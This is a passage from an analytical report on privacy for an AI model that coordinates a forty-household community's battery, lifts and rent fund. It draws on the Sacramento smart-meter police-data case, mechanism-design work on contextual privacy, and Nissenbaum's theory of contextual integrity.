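SMUD had already made that kind of decision. For about a decade, police in the Sacramento area asked it for lists of homes with high electricity use, because growing cannabis indoors takes powerful lamps. California allows adults to grow up to six plants at home, and the police were looking for larger, unlicensed farms. Sometimes officers asked about a customer they already suspected. Other times they named a zip code and a threshold, and SMUD gave them a list of the households above it. Officers then investigated some of the people on the list and asked the utility for more information about them.

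The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation whose lawyers brought the case, counts more than 33,000 tips to police from searches that covered all 650,000 customers of the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD). Analysts also examined hourly readings for patterns they associated with growing cannabis. The monthly use treated as suspicious fell from 7,000 kWh in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, according to EFF figures quoted in Tuccille's *Sacramento Uses Smart Electric Meters To Spy on Residents* (2025). An average American home uses about 900 kWh a month, so the later threshold was about three times the average. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that SMUD's own analysts admitted that a heat pump, air conditioning or a large house could explain such use.

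Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor in Sacramento County, uses a lot of electricity because of a spinal cord injury. He charges an electric wheelchair at home and runs heating or air conditioning almost constantly because his body can't regulate its temperature properly. His sworn *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) says that in May 2020 two sheriff's deputies came to his gate, told him that his electric utility, SMUD, had reported high usage, and accused him of growing marijuana. When he refused to let them in without a warrant, one of them called him a liar and threatened to come back and arrest him. A deputy also put his hand over his holstered gun. According to the declaration, deputies had pushed past Nguyen a few years earlier and searched the house, but found nothing. It also says that SMUD at first denied giving the sheriff his data,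 then admitted it a few days later.

The deputies had been told only that his home used a lot of electricity. Finding that out didn't require load disaggregation, and an old-fashioned meter would also have shown it. Smart meters made it practical to check every home in a zip code for high use several times a year.

Nguyen sued in 2022 with Khurshid Khoja, a lawyer who represents cannabis growers, and the Asian American Liberation Network, a non-profit organisation. They accused SMUD and the City of Sacramento of violating the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and section 8381 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which bars publicly owned utilities from disclosing customers' consumption data except in narrow circumstances. An exception in the state's public-records law lets police obtain the data for an "ongoing investigation".

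They also alleged that the programme targeted Asian residents. Tuccille cites the *Sacramento Bee*'s finding that 86 per cent of the penalties Sacramento police imposed between 2017 and 2019 fell on Asian people, who made up 18 per cent of the city. In a 2017 email about suspected growers, a SMUD employee remarked on the number of Asian people listed at one address. SMUD replied that an outside tip had already described the suspects as Asian and that its employee was only corroborating it. SMUD maintained in its *Notice of Motion to Strike or, Alternatively, to Tax Costs* (2026) that its opponents had dropped the discrimination theory after years of searching its records. The opponents' lawyers still listed ethnic profiling among the programme's harms in 2026, but the court did not rule on it.

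SMUD argued in its defence that state law obliged it to answer police requests, that it was not a police force and searched nobody, and that California courts had found no reasonable expectation of privacy in the amount of electricity a home receives. It also claimed that customers had consented, because its privacy policy mentioned law enforcement and every bill carried a link to the policy. About 40 per cent of customers had joined before the disclosure law existed, but SMUD held that they consented by continuing to use and pay for power. It said that officers used the lists to narrow down suspects, then made their own inquiries before asking for more information.

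SMUD's best argument was that the readings it shared were hourly, and that its opponents' own expert had long held that intervals of more than half an hour did not invade privacy. EFF had said the meters recorded usage every fifteen minutes. SMUD was largely right if the concern is whether an analyst can tell when someone uses a kettle. But hourly readings can still show when a family gets up or goes on holiday, and the information that caused Nguyen's trouble was even less detailed.

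In November 2025 Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled against SMUD on the statute. She found that regular requests covering whole zip codes, with no report of a crime, were not an ongoing investigation. SMUD had drafted the form that police used, with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. EFF's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* quotes her finding that SMUD knew the requests reflected only the city's general interest in enforcing marijuana laws.

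Her ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) records that the constitutional claim failed, as did both claims against the city and its police chief, and that the non-profit had no standing to sue. EFF disagrees with the constitutional ruling and argues that the judge overlooked SMUD's own search, in which it went through detailed readings at the request of the police and passed on its conclusions. The order that followed in January, Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), orders SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code "in the absence of an 'ongoing investigation'". Police can still ask about individual suspects. A trial court's ruling also doesn't bind other California courts, although it may make other utilities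 more careful.

At the October 2025 hearing, the lawyers for Nguyen and Khoja thought an appeal highly likely. SMUD instead announced that it would "happily comply" and that it was grateful to be free of a "labor-intensive" kind of request. In February 2026, SMUD asked the court to refuse its opponents' claim for $19,880 in costs or cut it to $6,637. In March, the lawyers for Nguyen and Khoja asked for about $2.09 million in fees, with a hearing set for 24 April.

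### What carries over to a shared assistant

Naperville's residents depended on a policy that their own utility had written. Sacramento's residents had a statute, which ought to be stronger, but SMUD itself decided whether each request met the exception, and for years nobody outside checked. SMUD's customers also had some formal power, since voters elect its board. Stopping the programme still took lawyers more than four years and 2,192 hours, partly because SMUD had not kept many of its communications with the police. Forty households could not pay for that. Their committee would do better to log every request for members' data, let members inspect the log, and follow the Dutch example of not collecting detail that the job doesn't need. This matters for police requests too, since the police can go to an AI company as well as to a utility.

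SMUD's complaint about labour should worry a community considering an assistant. Somebody had to run each search and prepare each list, and the need for that work didn't prevent 33,000 tips. An organiser could get such a list from an assistant by typing one question.

Customers in Sacramento could opt out by paying $147 to set up a traditional meter and $14 a month to keep it, or $315 in the first year. Only about one customer in a thousand has one. SMUD treated the opt-out as a reason no court order was necessary, but such a low number can't show that the other customers were content. Some may not have known about the lists, and others may not have been able to afford $315. The old meter also wouldn't have hidden high use over three months from the utility. In the forty households, a member who opted out would probably get worse service, such as a charging slot only when nobody else wants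 it. Members should be able to book through a person, on the same terms and without having to explain why.

The benefits carry over as well. According to SMUD, even the expert who testified against it agreed that smart meters have significant advantages. A community that refused all metering would run its battery flat on cold evenings and might not learn of a blackout in the home with the breathing machine until somebody phoned. But most of these benefits don't require letting the organisers browse each home's readings.

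The comparison is weaker in other respects. The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, and both American utilities were public bodies, so members of a private scheme may have no constitutional claim against its operator. But they can change operators or go back to a rota, whereas Nguyen could buy electricity only from SMUD.

An assistant could also hold far more information than a meter. SMUD's analysts could see how much electricity a customer used but had to guess why. The forty households' assistant might have been told about Nguyen's wheelchair and constant heating, and could have explained the high use before anyone grew suspicious. To get that protection, he would have had to put his medical history in the same system that drew attention to him.

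## How much a coordinator needs to know

The argument's first premise is that a coordinator needs information about members to allocate shared resources well. This is plainly true of lifts, but it is harder to say how much the assistant has to learn about the forty households overall. Economists study this question in mechanism design, the theory of rules that turn people's private information into shared decisions.

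### What a price leaves out

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts an economy depends on are never all in one place. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer and an estate agent knows of a passing opportunity, and no central planner could gather all such facts in time to use them. Hayek thought that prices largely solve this problem. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know which happened, or who has the tin now. Hayek called this the price system's "economy of knowledge".

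He was writing about efficiency, but coordinating with less information can also protect privacy. If the forty households charged more for slots on busy evenings, the assistant wouldn't have to ask about the nurse's shifts. She drives forty miles before dawn, so she would probably buy a slot, while the retired couple, whose car is nearly charged, probably wouldn't.

In the tin market, thousands of separate trades establish the right price. But when five neighbours want three slots on a Tuesday evening, the assistant has to find the price by asking them what they would pay, and it may learn more from their answers than it needs.

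### Asking only what the decision needs

In *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, Haupt and Hitzig (2024) define exactly when a coordinator has learned too much. They separate the rule, which fixes the right decision for every possible combination of private facts, from the protocol, the series of questions the coordinator asks to apply the rule. A protocol has the shape of a tree. The coordinator starts at the root, where it knows nothing. Each answer, often a yes or a no, takes it down one branch and rules out some possibilities, and the next question can depend on the answers so far. The coordinator stops when it knows enough to decide.

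A protocol violates a member's contextual privacy if two things are true:

1. The coordinator's questions told her actual information apart from something else it might have been.
2. The decision would have been the same in either case, given everybody else's information.

Let φ be the rule, θᵢ the information of member i, and θ₋ᵢ the information of everyone else. The protocol produces a violation for member i if it distinguishes (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) from (θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) even though φ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = φ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ). A protocol is contextually private if it produces no violation for any member. Haupt and Hitzig compare this standard to the European Union's data protection law, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose.

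This can go wrong with only two people and two objects. Suppose Ana has booked a shared car for Saturday and Ben has booked it for Sunday. The rule is that they swap if each prefers the other's day, and otherwise keep their own. This is efficient, because they make any swap both would like, and individually rational, because neither ends up with a day they like less than their original one. The assistant asks Ana first, and asks Ben only if she would rather have Sunday.

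| Ana prefers | Ben prefers | Decision | Did Ana's answer matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday (her own day) | Sunday (his own day) | No swap | No |
| Saturday | Saturday | No swap | Yes, it prevented a swap |
| Sunday | Sunday | No swap | No |
| Sunday | Saturday | Swap | Yes |

If Ben wants to keep Sunday, the assistant has learned Ana's preference unnecessarily. It couldn't have known this beforehand, and if it had asked Ben first, it might have learned his preference unnecessarily instead.

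Haupt and Hitzig prove that this happens whenever several people could change a decision together but none of them could change it alone. When Ana and Ben both like the day they have, for example, they would swap only if both changed their answers. A coordinator that questions people one at a time has to ask one of them first, and that person's answer makes no difference because the other would have refused the swap anyway.

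A coordinator can keep answers it didn't need and use them later, including ones Ana may not mind sharing, such as her preference for Saturdays. Haupt and Hitzig cite a 2022 lawsuit alleging that Google stored the losing bids from its advertising auctions and used them against the same advertisers in later dealings.

### Which rules work one person at a time

Taking turns in a fixed order passes the test. The household at the top of the list picks any charging slot, the next household picks from what is left, and so on. Each answer settles what that household gets, so the assistant uses everything it collects and never learns anybody's second choice. Members also have no reason to lie. But the order ignores need. If the nurse is fourth on the list on a night with three slots, she gets nothing, even if she needs her car for work the next morning. Rotating the list would be fairer over a month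 but wouldn't solve this problem.

A first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, can also be private. The coordinator starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody accepts. It learns only what the winner will pay and that nobody else would have paid that much, and it needs both facts to decide who wins and what she pays. But bidders have to guess one another's bids, because a person who bids everything the slot is worth to her gains nothing by winning.

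The second-price auction removes the guessing because the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, so everybody can bid what the slot is worth to them. But it can't be private when the coordinator questions people one at a time. Suppose one household bids 40 cents and two others bid 25, so the winner pays 25. Either of the other two could have bid less without changing the price, but if both had, the price would have fallen. One of them has therefore revealed something that didn't affect the outcome. With at least three bidders and enough possible bids, the problem arises even without ties.

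A coordinator can still choose whose privacy to give up. In an ordinary rising-price auction, every loser reveals the exact price at which he drops out. Haupt and Hitzig designed a version in which only two people bid at a time, and when one drops out, another joins at the current price. In their example, four bidders value an object at 4, 3, 8 and 2. The fourth bidder joins when the price is already 4 and says no once, so the coordinator never learns that his value is 2. The second bidder, who is questioned early, reveals that hers is 3. A coordinator can therefore question the people it most wants to protect last, when their answers are least likely to reveal more than it needs. For the rent fund, that might mean starting with members who don't mind discussing their finances.

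Stable matching rules fail for a different reason. Schools use them to assign places, and a community might use one to match passengers to volunteers' cars, with wheelchair users having priority for the car with a ramp. A matching is stable if nobody would prefer a place held by someone with lower priority for it. Suppose Ben has the place in the car with the ramp. Whether Ana wants it matters only if her priority is higher than his, and his priority matters only if somebody else wants the place. The coordinator has to ask one of them first, before it knows whether the answer will matter. Haupt and Hitzig prove that every stable rule has this problem, however good the software, when people's priorities are private, there are exactly as many places as people, and the coordinator questions people one at a time.

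### Counting without names

Suppose the forty households vote on buying a second battery, and 27 are in favour. A committee that went from door to door would learn how each household voted, even though no single vote decided the result. With a secret ballot, a long-established solution to this problem, the committee learns that 27 households said yes but not which ones. Haupt and Hitzig extend the idea to other decisions with what this report calls count queries, questions answered with the number of people who meet a condition, not their identities.

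Count queries suit the charging slots well. Suppose five households want three slots and would pay up to 12, 18, 25, 33 and 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they submit sealed bids, the assistant learns what each household would pay. It gives the slots to the three highest bidders and might charge them 18 cents, the highest losing bid.

With count queries, the assistant asks how many households want a slot at 10 cents. Five do, which is too many, so it asks how many want one at 20 cents. Three do, and each takes a slot and pays 20 cents. The same three cars charge as before, but the assistant has learned only the two counts and who took the slots. It can work out that the three winners would pay at least 20 cents and that the other two would pay between 10 and 20. It does not learn that one household would have paid 40 cents.

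At 10 cents, the assistant strictly needed to know only that more than three households wanted a slot, not how many did. The size of the price steps matters too. If the second household had valued a slot at 22 cents instead of 18, four households would have wanted one at 20 cents and only two at 30, so the assistant would have had to try a price in between.

*Contextual Privacy* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2022) reports that anonymous counting lets a coordinator run a second-price auction without learning more than it needs to. The same is true, under some extra conditions, of markets with a single price for everyone. The price in these cases depends on how many people want to buy, so the coordinator can find it without knowing who they are. Counting isn't enough for deferred acceptance, the standard procedure for stable matching, or top trading cycles, the standard procedure for exchanging houses,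 because those decisions depend on who wants what. Even in Ana and Ben's swap, counting can reveal slightly too much. If the assistant counts how many of them want to swap and gets one, it learns that one of them was disappointed, which it didn't need to know.

Members also have to trust whoever counts the answers. If they reply from their phones, the assistant may receive five named answers and add them up itself. Members would then have only its operator's promise to delete the names. Paper slips in a box would avoid this, as would the kind of cryptography that Danish sugar-beet farmers have used in an auction.

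A more serious limit is that the theorems cover one decision, while the community has to make a new decision about the battery every evening. After a month of auctions, the assistant knows which households bought slots on expensive nights and which dropped out as soon as the price rose. Each evening's questions may have been necessary, but together the answers give a fair picture of who has money to spare. To prevent this, the community would have to delete the list of winners once the cars had charged and households had paid their bills.

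### What the neighbours can work out

So far the aim has been to keep information from the coordinator, but members may worry more about what other members learn. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2025) proves that privacy from the coordinator often conflicts with privacy from other members. If Ana wants to keep Saturday, the assistant has no reason to ask Ben anything. But if Ben knows how the assistant works, he can infer from its silence that Ana refused. The assistant could hide this by asking him anyway, but then it would collect an answer it doesn't need.

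The same conflict arises in a first-price auction. With sealed bids, the coordinator sees every bid, but the losers learn only that they lost. If the price instead falls until someone accepts it, the coordinator never sees the losing bids, but every loser sees what the winner paid. Gao and Tang show that the conflict is unavoidable when a person's answer matters in some circumstances but not in others, and the result alone doesn't tell them which circumstances they are in. Any procedure that relies on direct questions must then reveal something unnecessary, either to the coordinator or to that person.

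A community can still avoid procedures that reveal more than necessary. For example, unlike a sealed-bid second-price auction, an ordinary rising-price auction hides the winner's full value from the coordinator, and it reveals no more to the bidders.

For lifts, the conflict could be dangerous. Suppose the woman with the violent former husband needs a lift on Thursday at two, and the assistant asks every volunteer except him whether they are free. If he hears about this from another driver, he may guess who the passenger is and when she will be out. The assistant should therefore ask him as well and ignore his reply. It would learn whether he is free that afternoon, which it doesn't need to know, but her safety matters more. Gao and Tang don't say which kind of privacy should come first, and this case suggests that no general answer would be right.

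### When the decision depends on need

Auctions discourage lying because a household that exaggerates how much it wants a slot may have to pay for it, but claims of need have no such check. Suppose the rent fund will give $500 each to the four households furthest behind on their rent. The committee could ask how many are at least one month behind, find that nine are, then ask how many are at least two months behind and find that four are. The other five would stay anonymous. But a household that owed nothing could claim to be three months behind and collect $500, so the committee needs some proof, usually documents.

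The stakes are higher for a member on home dialysis. His kidneys have failed, and a machine cleans his blood for several hours at a time. If a storm cuts off the grid and the battery can't supply everybody, he must have power. To arrange this, the assistant has to know how much electricity one home needs, when it needs it, and that this need comes before other people's, but it doesn't have to know about his kidneys. The community could establish his priority in four ways.

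He could tell the assistant everything. Power companies often ask for nearly as much. According to *Life support*, by the Australian network company Essential Energy, customers have to provide a form on which a doctor states what type of equipment they use, so his would name the dialysis machine. Full disclosure lets a coordinator make finer judgements, such as recognising that a dialysis session might be able to start two hours early while a neighbour's ventilator can't stop at all. But it also leaves his medical details with the operator and any organiser who can read the records.

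Alternatively, a clinic could give him a priority token, a signed statement that his household needs a certain amount of power until a certain date. His doctors already know about his illness, so nobody new has to learn of it. In Haupt and Hitzig's theory, a trusted third party removes every privacy violation by passing on only what the decision requires, and the clinic would be that third party. Guidance from New Zealand's Electricity Authority describes a similar arrangement, in which the health practitioner completes a form and the patient takes it to the power company. The token's wording could follow the Australian Energy Market Commission's *Draft National Energy Retail Amendment (Improving life support processes) Rule 2026* (2026). It defines a life-threatening condition by the likelihood of death or permanent injury if the life-support equipment loses power for a long time, and a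 doctor certifies this.

A token can still reveal that he is on dialysis. A signature from a kidney unit would suggest the diagnosis, so a family doctor should sign instead. If the token reserves four hours of power on three evenings a week, a neighbour who knows about dialysis might recognise the pattern. Reserving the same amount every evening would hide the pattern but leave some of the battery unused.

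Tokens are also unfair to people who can't easily see a doctor. AEMC's *Improving life support processes* (2026) reports that more than 225,000 Australian customers are registered for life support and that 70,000 of them have no medical confirmation. The commission decided not to require companies to remove these customers, partly because access to medical services varies. Tesla, which sells electricity in Australia, promises in *Life Support* to flag an account as soon as someone asks and allows 50 business days for the doctor's form. In New Zealand, according to the Electricity Authority's *If you rely on electricity for medical reasons*, a company must not cut off anyone who is applying for medically dependent status or disputing a refusal. The forty households should likewise give people priority while they wait for medical confirmation, because giving a healthy family priority for ten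 weeks is a much smaller mistake than refusing a dialysis patient for one night.

A bigger threat to the token may be that too many people qualify. British energy companies keep registers of customers with extra communication, access or safety needs. The National Audit Office's *Regulating water, energy and broadband to protect consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2026) found that 34 per cent of energy consumers were on one in 2024–25, up from 16 per cent in 2016–17. The registers cover many kinds of need and mostly bring better information and support, so this isn't evidence of cheating. But at the same rate, about fourteen of the forty households would have priority for the battery, which might not be able to supply them all.

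The community would then have to rank one need above another. From December 2027, the Australian rule will let doctors identify life-threatening cases, which should help companies respond to outages, but every registered customer will keep the same legal protections. Energy Consumers Australia's *Submission to Improving life support processes* (2026) objected even to separate categories, because they could make some people seem less deserving. It also pointed out that a device that helps one person may be essential to another. This is a good reason to let doctors assess each person's need rather than go by the type of device, but the community would still have to rank those needs when the battery is nearly empty.

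A third option is to let members declare their own priority, without giving a reason, on up to ten evenings a year. This is the most private arrangement, and the limit discourages cheating, because a family that uses an evening on a dinner party won't have it for an emergency. It would work well for the nurse if she had only a few early shifts a year. But the dialysis patient, with three sessions a week, would run out in the fourth week. Raising the limit to 156 evenings would cover him but would also let everybody else claim priority three times a week.

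Finally, the community could sell priority to the highest bidder. The assistant wouldn't have to ask about anyone's health, and a false claim would cost money. But the patient would have to pay for priority because he is ill, perhaps when he is too ill to work, and a neighbour who wanted to heat a hot tub could outbid him. Hayek's manufacturers could ignore why tin had become scarce, but here the reason a household needs power should decide who gets it, and a price doesn't include that reason. Giving every household the same monthly credits to bid with would stop the rich from outbidding the poor, but the patient would still need far more credits than anyone else.

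| Method | Privacy | Fairness to the dialysis patient | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Poor: the assistant holds his diagnosis and schedule | Good, if the organisers judge well | Hard if a doctor confirms the claim |
| Priority token from a clinic | Good: the assistant learns that the home has priority, how much power it needs and for how long | Good, if he can see a doctor | Needs a dishonest doctor or a forged token |
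| Self-declared priority with a yearly limit | Very good: no reasons given | Poor: he runs out within weeks | Easy, but limited |
| Payment | Good on health, but reveals what people will pay | Poor: illness costs him money | Costly to the cheat |

The community could combine these methods, using tokens for power that someone can't safely do without, self-declared priority for occasional emergencies, and count queries with prices or credits for ordinary charging. The patient would still need a backup plan. SA Power Networks' *Life support customers* warns that registering doesn't guarantee continuous power, and a battery can fail too. Kidney Care UK's *Managing home dialysis during a power cut or energy blackout* says planned emergency cuts are unlikely but would last at least three hours at a time, once or twice a day.

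The dialysis case also shows a weakness in contextual privacy as a standard. The standard tests whether the coordinator's questions are necessary for the rule, but not whether the rule is reasonable. A rule that ranked all forty households by the exact severity of their illnesses might pass the test even though it required everybody's medical file, because any page could change the ranking. The standard also counts an unnecessary fact about cents per kilowatt-hour as a violation, just as it does one about HIV. A committee may therefore protect its members more by choosing a simpler rule than by finding a cleverer way to question them.

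The first premise is therefore true, but it supports less of the argument than it seems to. Allocating the battery requires some information about members, though much less than the personal agents from Meta and OpenAI typically collect. Lifts and rent require more, but some of that information can stay with a doctor or landlord who already has it.

### Why a conversation collects more than a form

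All of these protocols depend on a coordinator that asks a definite question and stops once it can decide. Conversations with an AI assistant are usually less constrained. A paper form for a charging slot might have boxes only for the amount of charge, the earliest start and the latest finish. The member who asked for a later slot "because Dad's scan is at nine" would have had no place on it to mention the scan.

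People give reasons when they ask for a favour, and they can't tell from an empty message box which ones count. If the assistant responds to reasons, people gain by giving more. A member who notices that "Dad's scan" got her a better slot than "an early start" will mention her father's health again next time, and her neighbours may learn to do the same. An assistant that tries to be helpful may also ask further questions, and almost any answer could conceivably matter to some later request. Unlike Haupt and Hitzig's trees, the conversation has no point at which the questions must end.

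Conversation does have an advantage for people whose needs don't fit the boxes. Energy Consumers Australia's complaint about rigid categories also applies to drop-down menus, and some members may find it easier to explain themselves than to fill in a form. A community could keep this advantage by using two separate programs. One would talk to the member, fill in the three boxes, show her what it was about to send and then delete the conversation. The other would receive only the boxes and allocate the slots. This would keep a remark about a father's scan from the organisers, but the company running the first program would still receive the whole conversation unless the program ran on the member's own phone.

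## Contextual integrity: judging whether information goes where it should

A coordinator that asks only what it needs can still pass the answers to the wrong person. Haupt and Hitzig's standard of contextual privacy limits what the assistant learns, but it doesn't help a committee decide who else may hear about a member's arrears once she has disclosed them. Contextual integrity, a separate theory despite the similar name, addresses that question. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Her central claim is that people care less about restricting information than about whether it goes where it should. A man who tells his doctor how much he drinks hasn't lost any privacy, but he loses some if the doctor tells his employer.

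### The five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum starts from social settings such as medicine, friendship, schooling and voting. Each has its own roles, purposes and norms, including norms about information. To state such a norm fully, or to describe any movement of information, one has to specify five things:

1. The sender, who passes the information on.
2. The recipient, who gets it.
3. The subject, whom it is about.
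4. The type of information, such as an address, a diagnosis or a debt.
5. The transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender passes it to the recipient.

Consent is only one possible term. Patients speak in confidence, friends expect to hear something in return, taxpayers have no choice about disclosing, and companies buy mailing lists. In the forty households, a complete description might be that a member (sender) tells the treasurer (recipient) that her own household (subject) is two months behind on the rent (type), on the understanding that he will use this only to decide on her application (transmission principle).

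To judge a new practice, Nissenbaum first compares it with the established one. If the new practice changes any of the five parameters in a way that existing norms don't allow, she presumes that it violates privacy. She then considers whether it might still be an improvement, given the harm it could do, its effects on freedom, fairness and the distribution of power, and how well it serves the purposes of the setting. Showing that the new practice is morally better overcomes the presumption.

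Suppose that members used to tell the treasurer of a hardship fund about their arrears in person, and he kept a notebook. With the assistant, the operator also receives this information, and the software may store a member's words for years, so the presumption is against the change. But the fund exists to keep people in their homes, and some families may ask software for help when they would never have admitted a debt to a neighbour. If so, and if the operator deletes each request after payment, the assistant may serve the fund's purpose better than the notebook did. Keeping the requests to train the operator's models would not serve that purpose.

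Nissenbaum favours old norms because they may do more than anyone notices. In one of her examples, long-established voting practices, though imperfect, keep each ballot secret, protect voters from coercion and still produce an accurate count. A new voting machine could upset that balance.

### Secrecy and control

Privacy is more than secrecy, and Nissenbaum rejects the idea that information shared with anyone is then "up for grabs". Any of the neighbours can see the nurse drive off before dawn, but she would still lose privacy if the assistant logged every departure. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, quotes Nissenbaum's comparison between ten people who each see the contents of a shopper's cart on a different occasion and one party that records and stores them. Both cases involve the same type of information, but the recipient and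 the terms differ.

Others define privacy as control over information about oneself. This suits the woman with the violent former husband, who should have a veto over who learns her address. But it lets a tap on "I agree" justify almost anything. It also implies that patients lose privacy whenever the law requires doctors to report certain diseases to health officials. Nissenbaum defends such reporting as supporting the values of health care itself, rather than as a trade of the patient's interests for other people's.

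### Five flows among the forty households

The table applies the theory to five flows, and then to a version of each with one part changed. The verdicts are based on fairly ordinary norms about charity, lifts and emergencies, which a real community might not share.

| Flow | Verdict | One change | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member tells the assistant that she is behind on her rent | Acceptable, if it uses this only for her application | Sender: a neighbour reports her arrears without asking her | Breach: people apply to a fund for themselves |
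| The assistant shows her request to the organisers who decide on payments | Acceptable: the committee has always read applications | Recipient: her employer sees it | Breach: he has no part in the decision |
| The assistant tells a volunteer that "the Ali family needs a driver" | Acceptable: a driver has to know whom to collect | Type: the message adds that Mr Ali is starting chemotherapy | Breach, unless he wants the driver to know |
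| A hallway screen shows neighbours how much of the battery each household uses | Breach: neighbours don't normally read one another's meters, and a low figure may reveal an empty home | Subject: the screen shows only the total for all forty households | Acceptable |
| The assistant gives a city agency a list of addresses during a flood | Acceptable: rescuers need to know where people live | Transmission principle: the agency may keep the list and use it to look for illegal lodgers | Breach: members' addresses were for the rescue only |

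Sending the member's rent request to the assistant departs further from the old practice than showing it to the committee does, although it looks harmless. Organisers always read applications, but no software company did. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026), in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*, describe a similar concern among researchers who met in Illinois in June 2026. The researchers thought it can be hard to tell who is acting when an AI agent is involved, who receives the data and whose interests the agent serves. A committee that draws up its own table should therefore add the operator as a recipient in every row.

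Mr Ali's case is also difficult because the driver has to know where to take him, and the address of a cancer centre reveals as much as the word "chemotherapy". If the centre is part of a larger hospital, the assistant could give the main entrance instead.

### Norms for a new kind of coordinator

An assistant that runs a battery, a car scheme and a rent fund is new, so it isn't obvious which established norms apply to it. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that the relevant setting is a social domain, such as health or friendship, rather than a technology or a company's business model. By this reasoning, the norms of a rent fund still apply when software runs it, and the assistant's operator takes on the treasurer's duty of confidence.

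Prégent objects that norms get their authority from the setting that shaped them, so they can't simply be applied to another. Her main example is Nissenbaum's comparison of web search with a library, where librarians keep readers' borrowing confidential. One could equally compare web search with newspapers or the Yellow Pages and reach a much more permissive conclusion. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that the library comparison could also justify less privacy. He had to hand over his driving licence to get his son a library card, so by analogy Google could demand identification before every search.

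This objection is stronger against web search than against a rent fund. Prégent accepts the theory when a new tool does an old job in the same setting, and neighbours were lending cars and helping with rent long before AI. But having one system do all of it is new. No treasurer ever saw a family's electricity use and clinic trips alongside its rent application, so there is no norm about whether a treasurer should see them together.

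According to Prégent, Nissenbaum concedes that the relevant norms sometimes can't be found, but replies that other theories of privacy do no better in such cases. But even without an established norm, a committee can ask whether the fund needs the electricity data, which it plainly doesn't. At the Illinois symposium, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe recommended combining contextual integrity with data minimisation, the legal principle that organisations should collect only what a purpose requires. An operator can shape people's expectations until an intrusive practice seems normal, which the symposium report calls "context gaming". Asking whether the data is necessary may catch this. However, an operator can also define its purpose so broadly that it seems to need everything, and then members' expectations are the better check.

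### Unjust and disputed norms

Comparing a flow of information with established norms can miss harm when the norms themselves are bad. Suppose that messages about a household's money have always gone to the husband, and a wife applies to the fund because she is planning to leave him. If the assistant follows the custom, he learns of her plans even though no norm has been broken. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, makes the general point that a technology can reinforce an imbalance of power without violating any established norm. He adds that a norm may survive because it suits the powerful.

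One could reply that the custom itself would certainly fail the moral half of Nissenbaum's test. But someone has to think of applying the test to the custom, and the wife, who has the best reason to raise the issue, can't safely do so.

Members may also disagree about what the norm should be. Some might want the hallway noticeboard to name everyone who gets money from the fund, to prevent favouritism, while others would find that humiliating. James Rule, a sociologist whom Prégent cites, thinks there is almost no chance that reasonable people will agree on which norm should prevail. That seems too pessimistic for forty neighbours with a specific question. If they consider who should see each type of information, both sides might accept a noticeboard that lists only amounts and an auditor who sees the names. If they still disagree, they need a fair way to make rules together, which a later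 section covers.

A lack of complaints doesn't prove that members accept a practice. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high-school students about the software their schools used. Most were comfortable with the collection of academic data, but students often have no choice about using such software, and the researchers suggested that some of this acceptance may have been mere compliance. Similarly, a family that needs help with its rent may go along with a practice because it has little choice.

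Diamantis also worries that if a company alters its practices a little at a time, it never departs far from what people are used to, and each new practice becomes the norm for judging the next. He is writing about courts and large corporations, but an assistant that gains a new feature every few months could have the same effect on a small community. The forty households could protect themselves by writing down who may learn what before they install the assistant, then comparing every later change with that document rather than with last year's habits.

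### Stored data and power

Individually acceptable flows can still build up an unacceptable store of data. The theory can address part of this problem because combining records is itself a flow. When the assistant infers from household 17's combined records that someone there is ill, it creates a new type of information and moves it from one setting into another.

Nissenbaum's 2004 article builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that an advantage in one sphere of life, such as wealth, should not buy advantages in others, such as political office. An organiser who uses the tool library's loan book to threaten a man's support from the rent fund does something similar with information. Nissenbaum argues that public surveillance, which violates contextual integrity, is unjust and even tyrannical.

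The theory is much less useful for data that stays where it is. If the operator holds ten years of meter readings and never combines them or passes them on, there is no new flow of information to judge. Keeping the readings is a breach if members handed them over on the understanding that the operator would soon delete them, but if nobody discussed deletion, there may be no norm to break.

Contextual integrity is also hard to apply to raw signals. Nissenbaum accepts in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning, and so fall entirely outside the theory's norms. A meter reading of 1,700 watts at seven in the morning means almost as little until software infers from it that somebody is up.

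The argument's second premise was that whoever holds information about members gains power over them. Contextual integrity identifies people who should not have particular information at all, such as the employer who sees a rent application, and a community that kept the information from them would take away some of this power. But the organiser reads the applications because that is his job. He receives the information appropriately, and he could still hint to the neighbours that a family is in debt. He would breach contextual integrity only if he dropped the hint, so a community that meets the standard still leaves him with the power to do it.

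Nissenbaum includes effects on power among the things to weigh but, as Diamantis points out, doesn't rank them against the rest. Whether the organiser dominates the applicants depends on who can check him, which is a question for Pettit's theory rather than hers. She warns against letting everybody see everything, because information is more useful to the strong than to the weak. If the committee opened its files to all forty households, the family in debt would learn that other people had debts too, while a neighbour who wanted to buy their house cheaply would learn when to make an offer.

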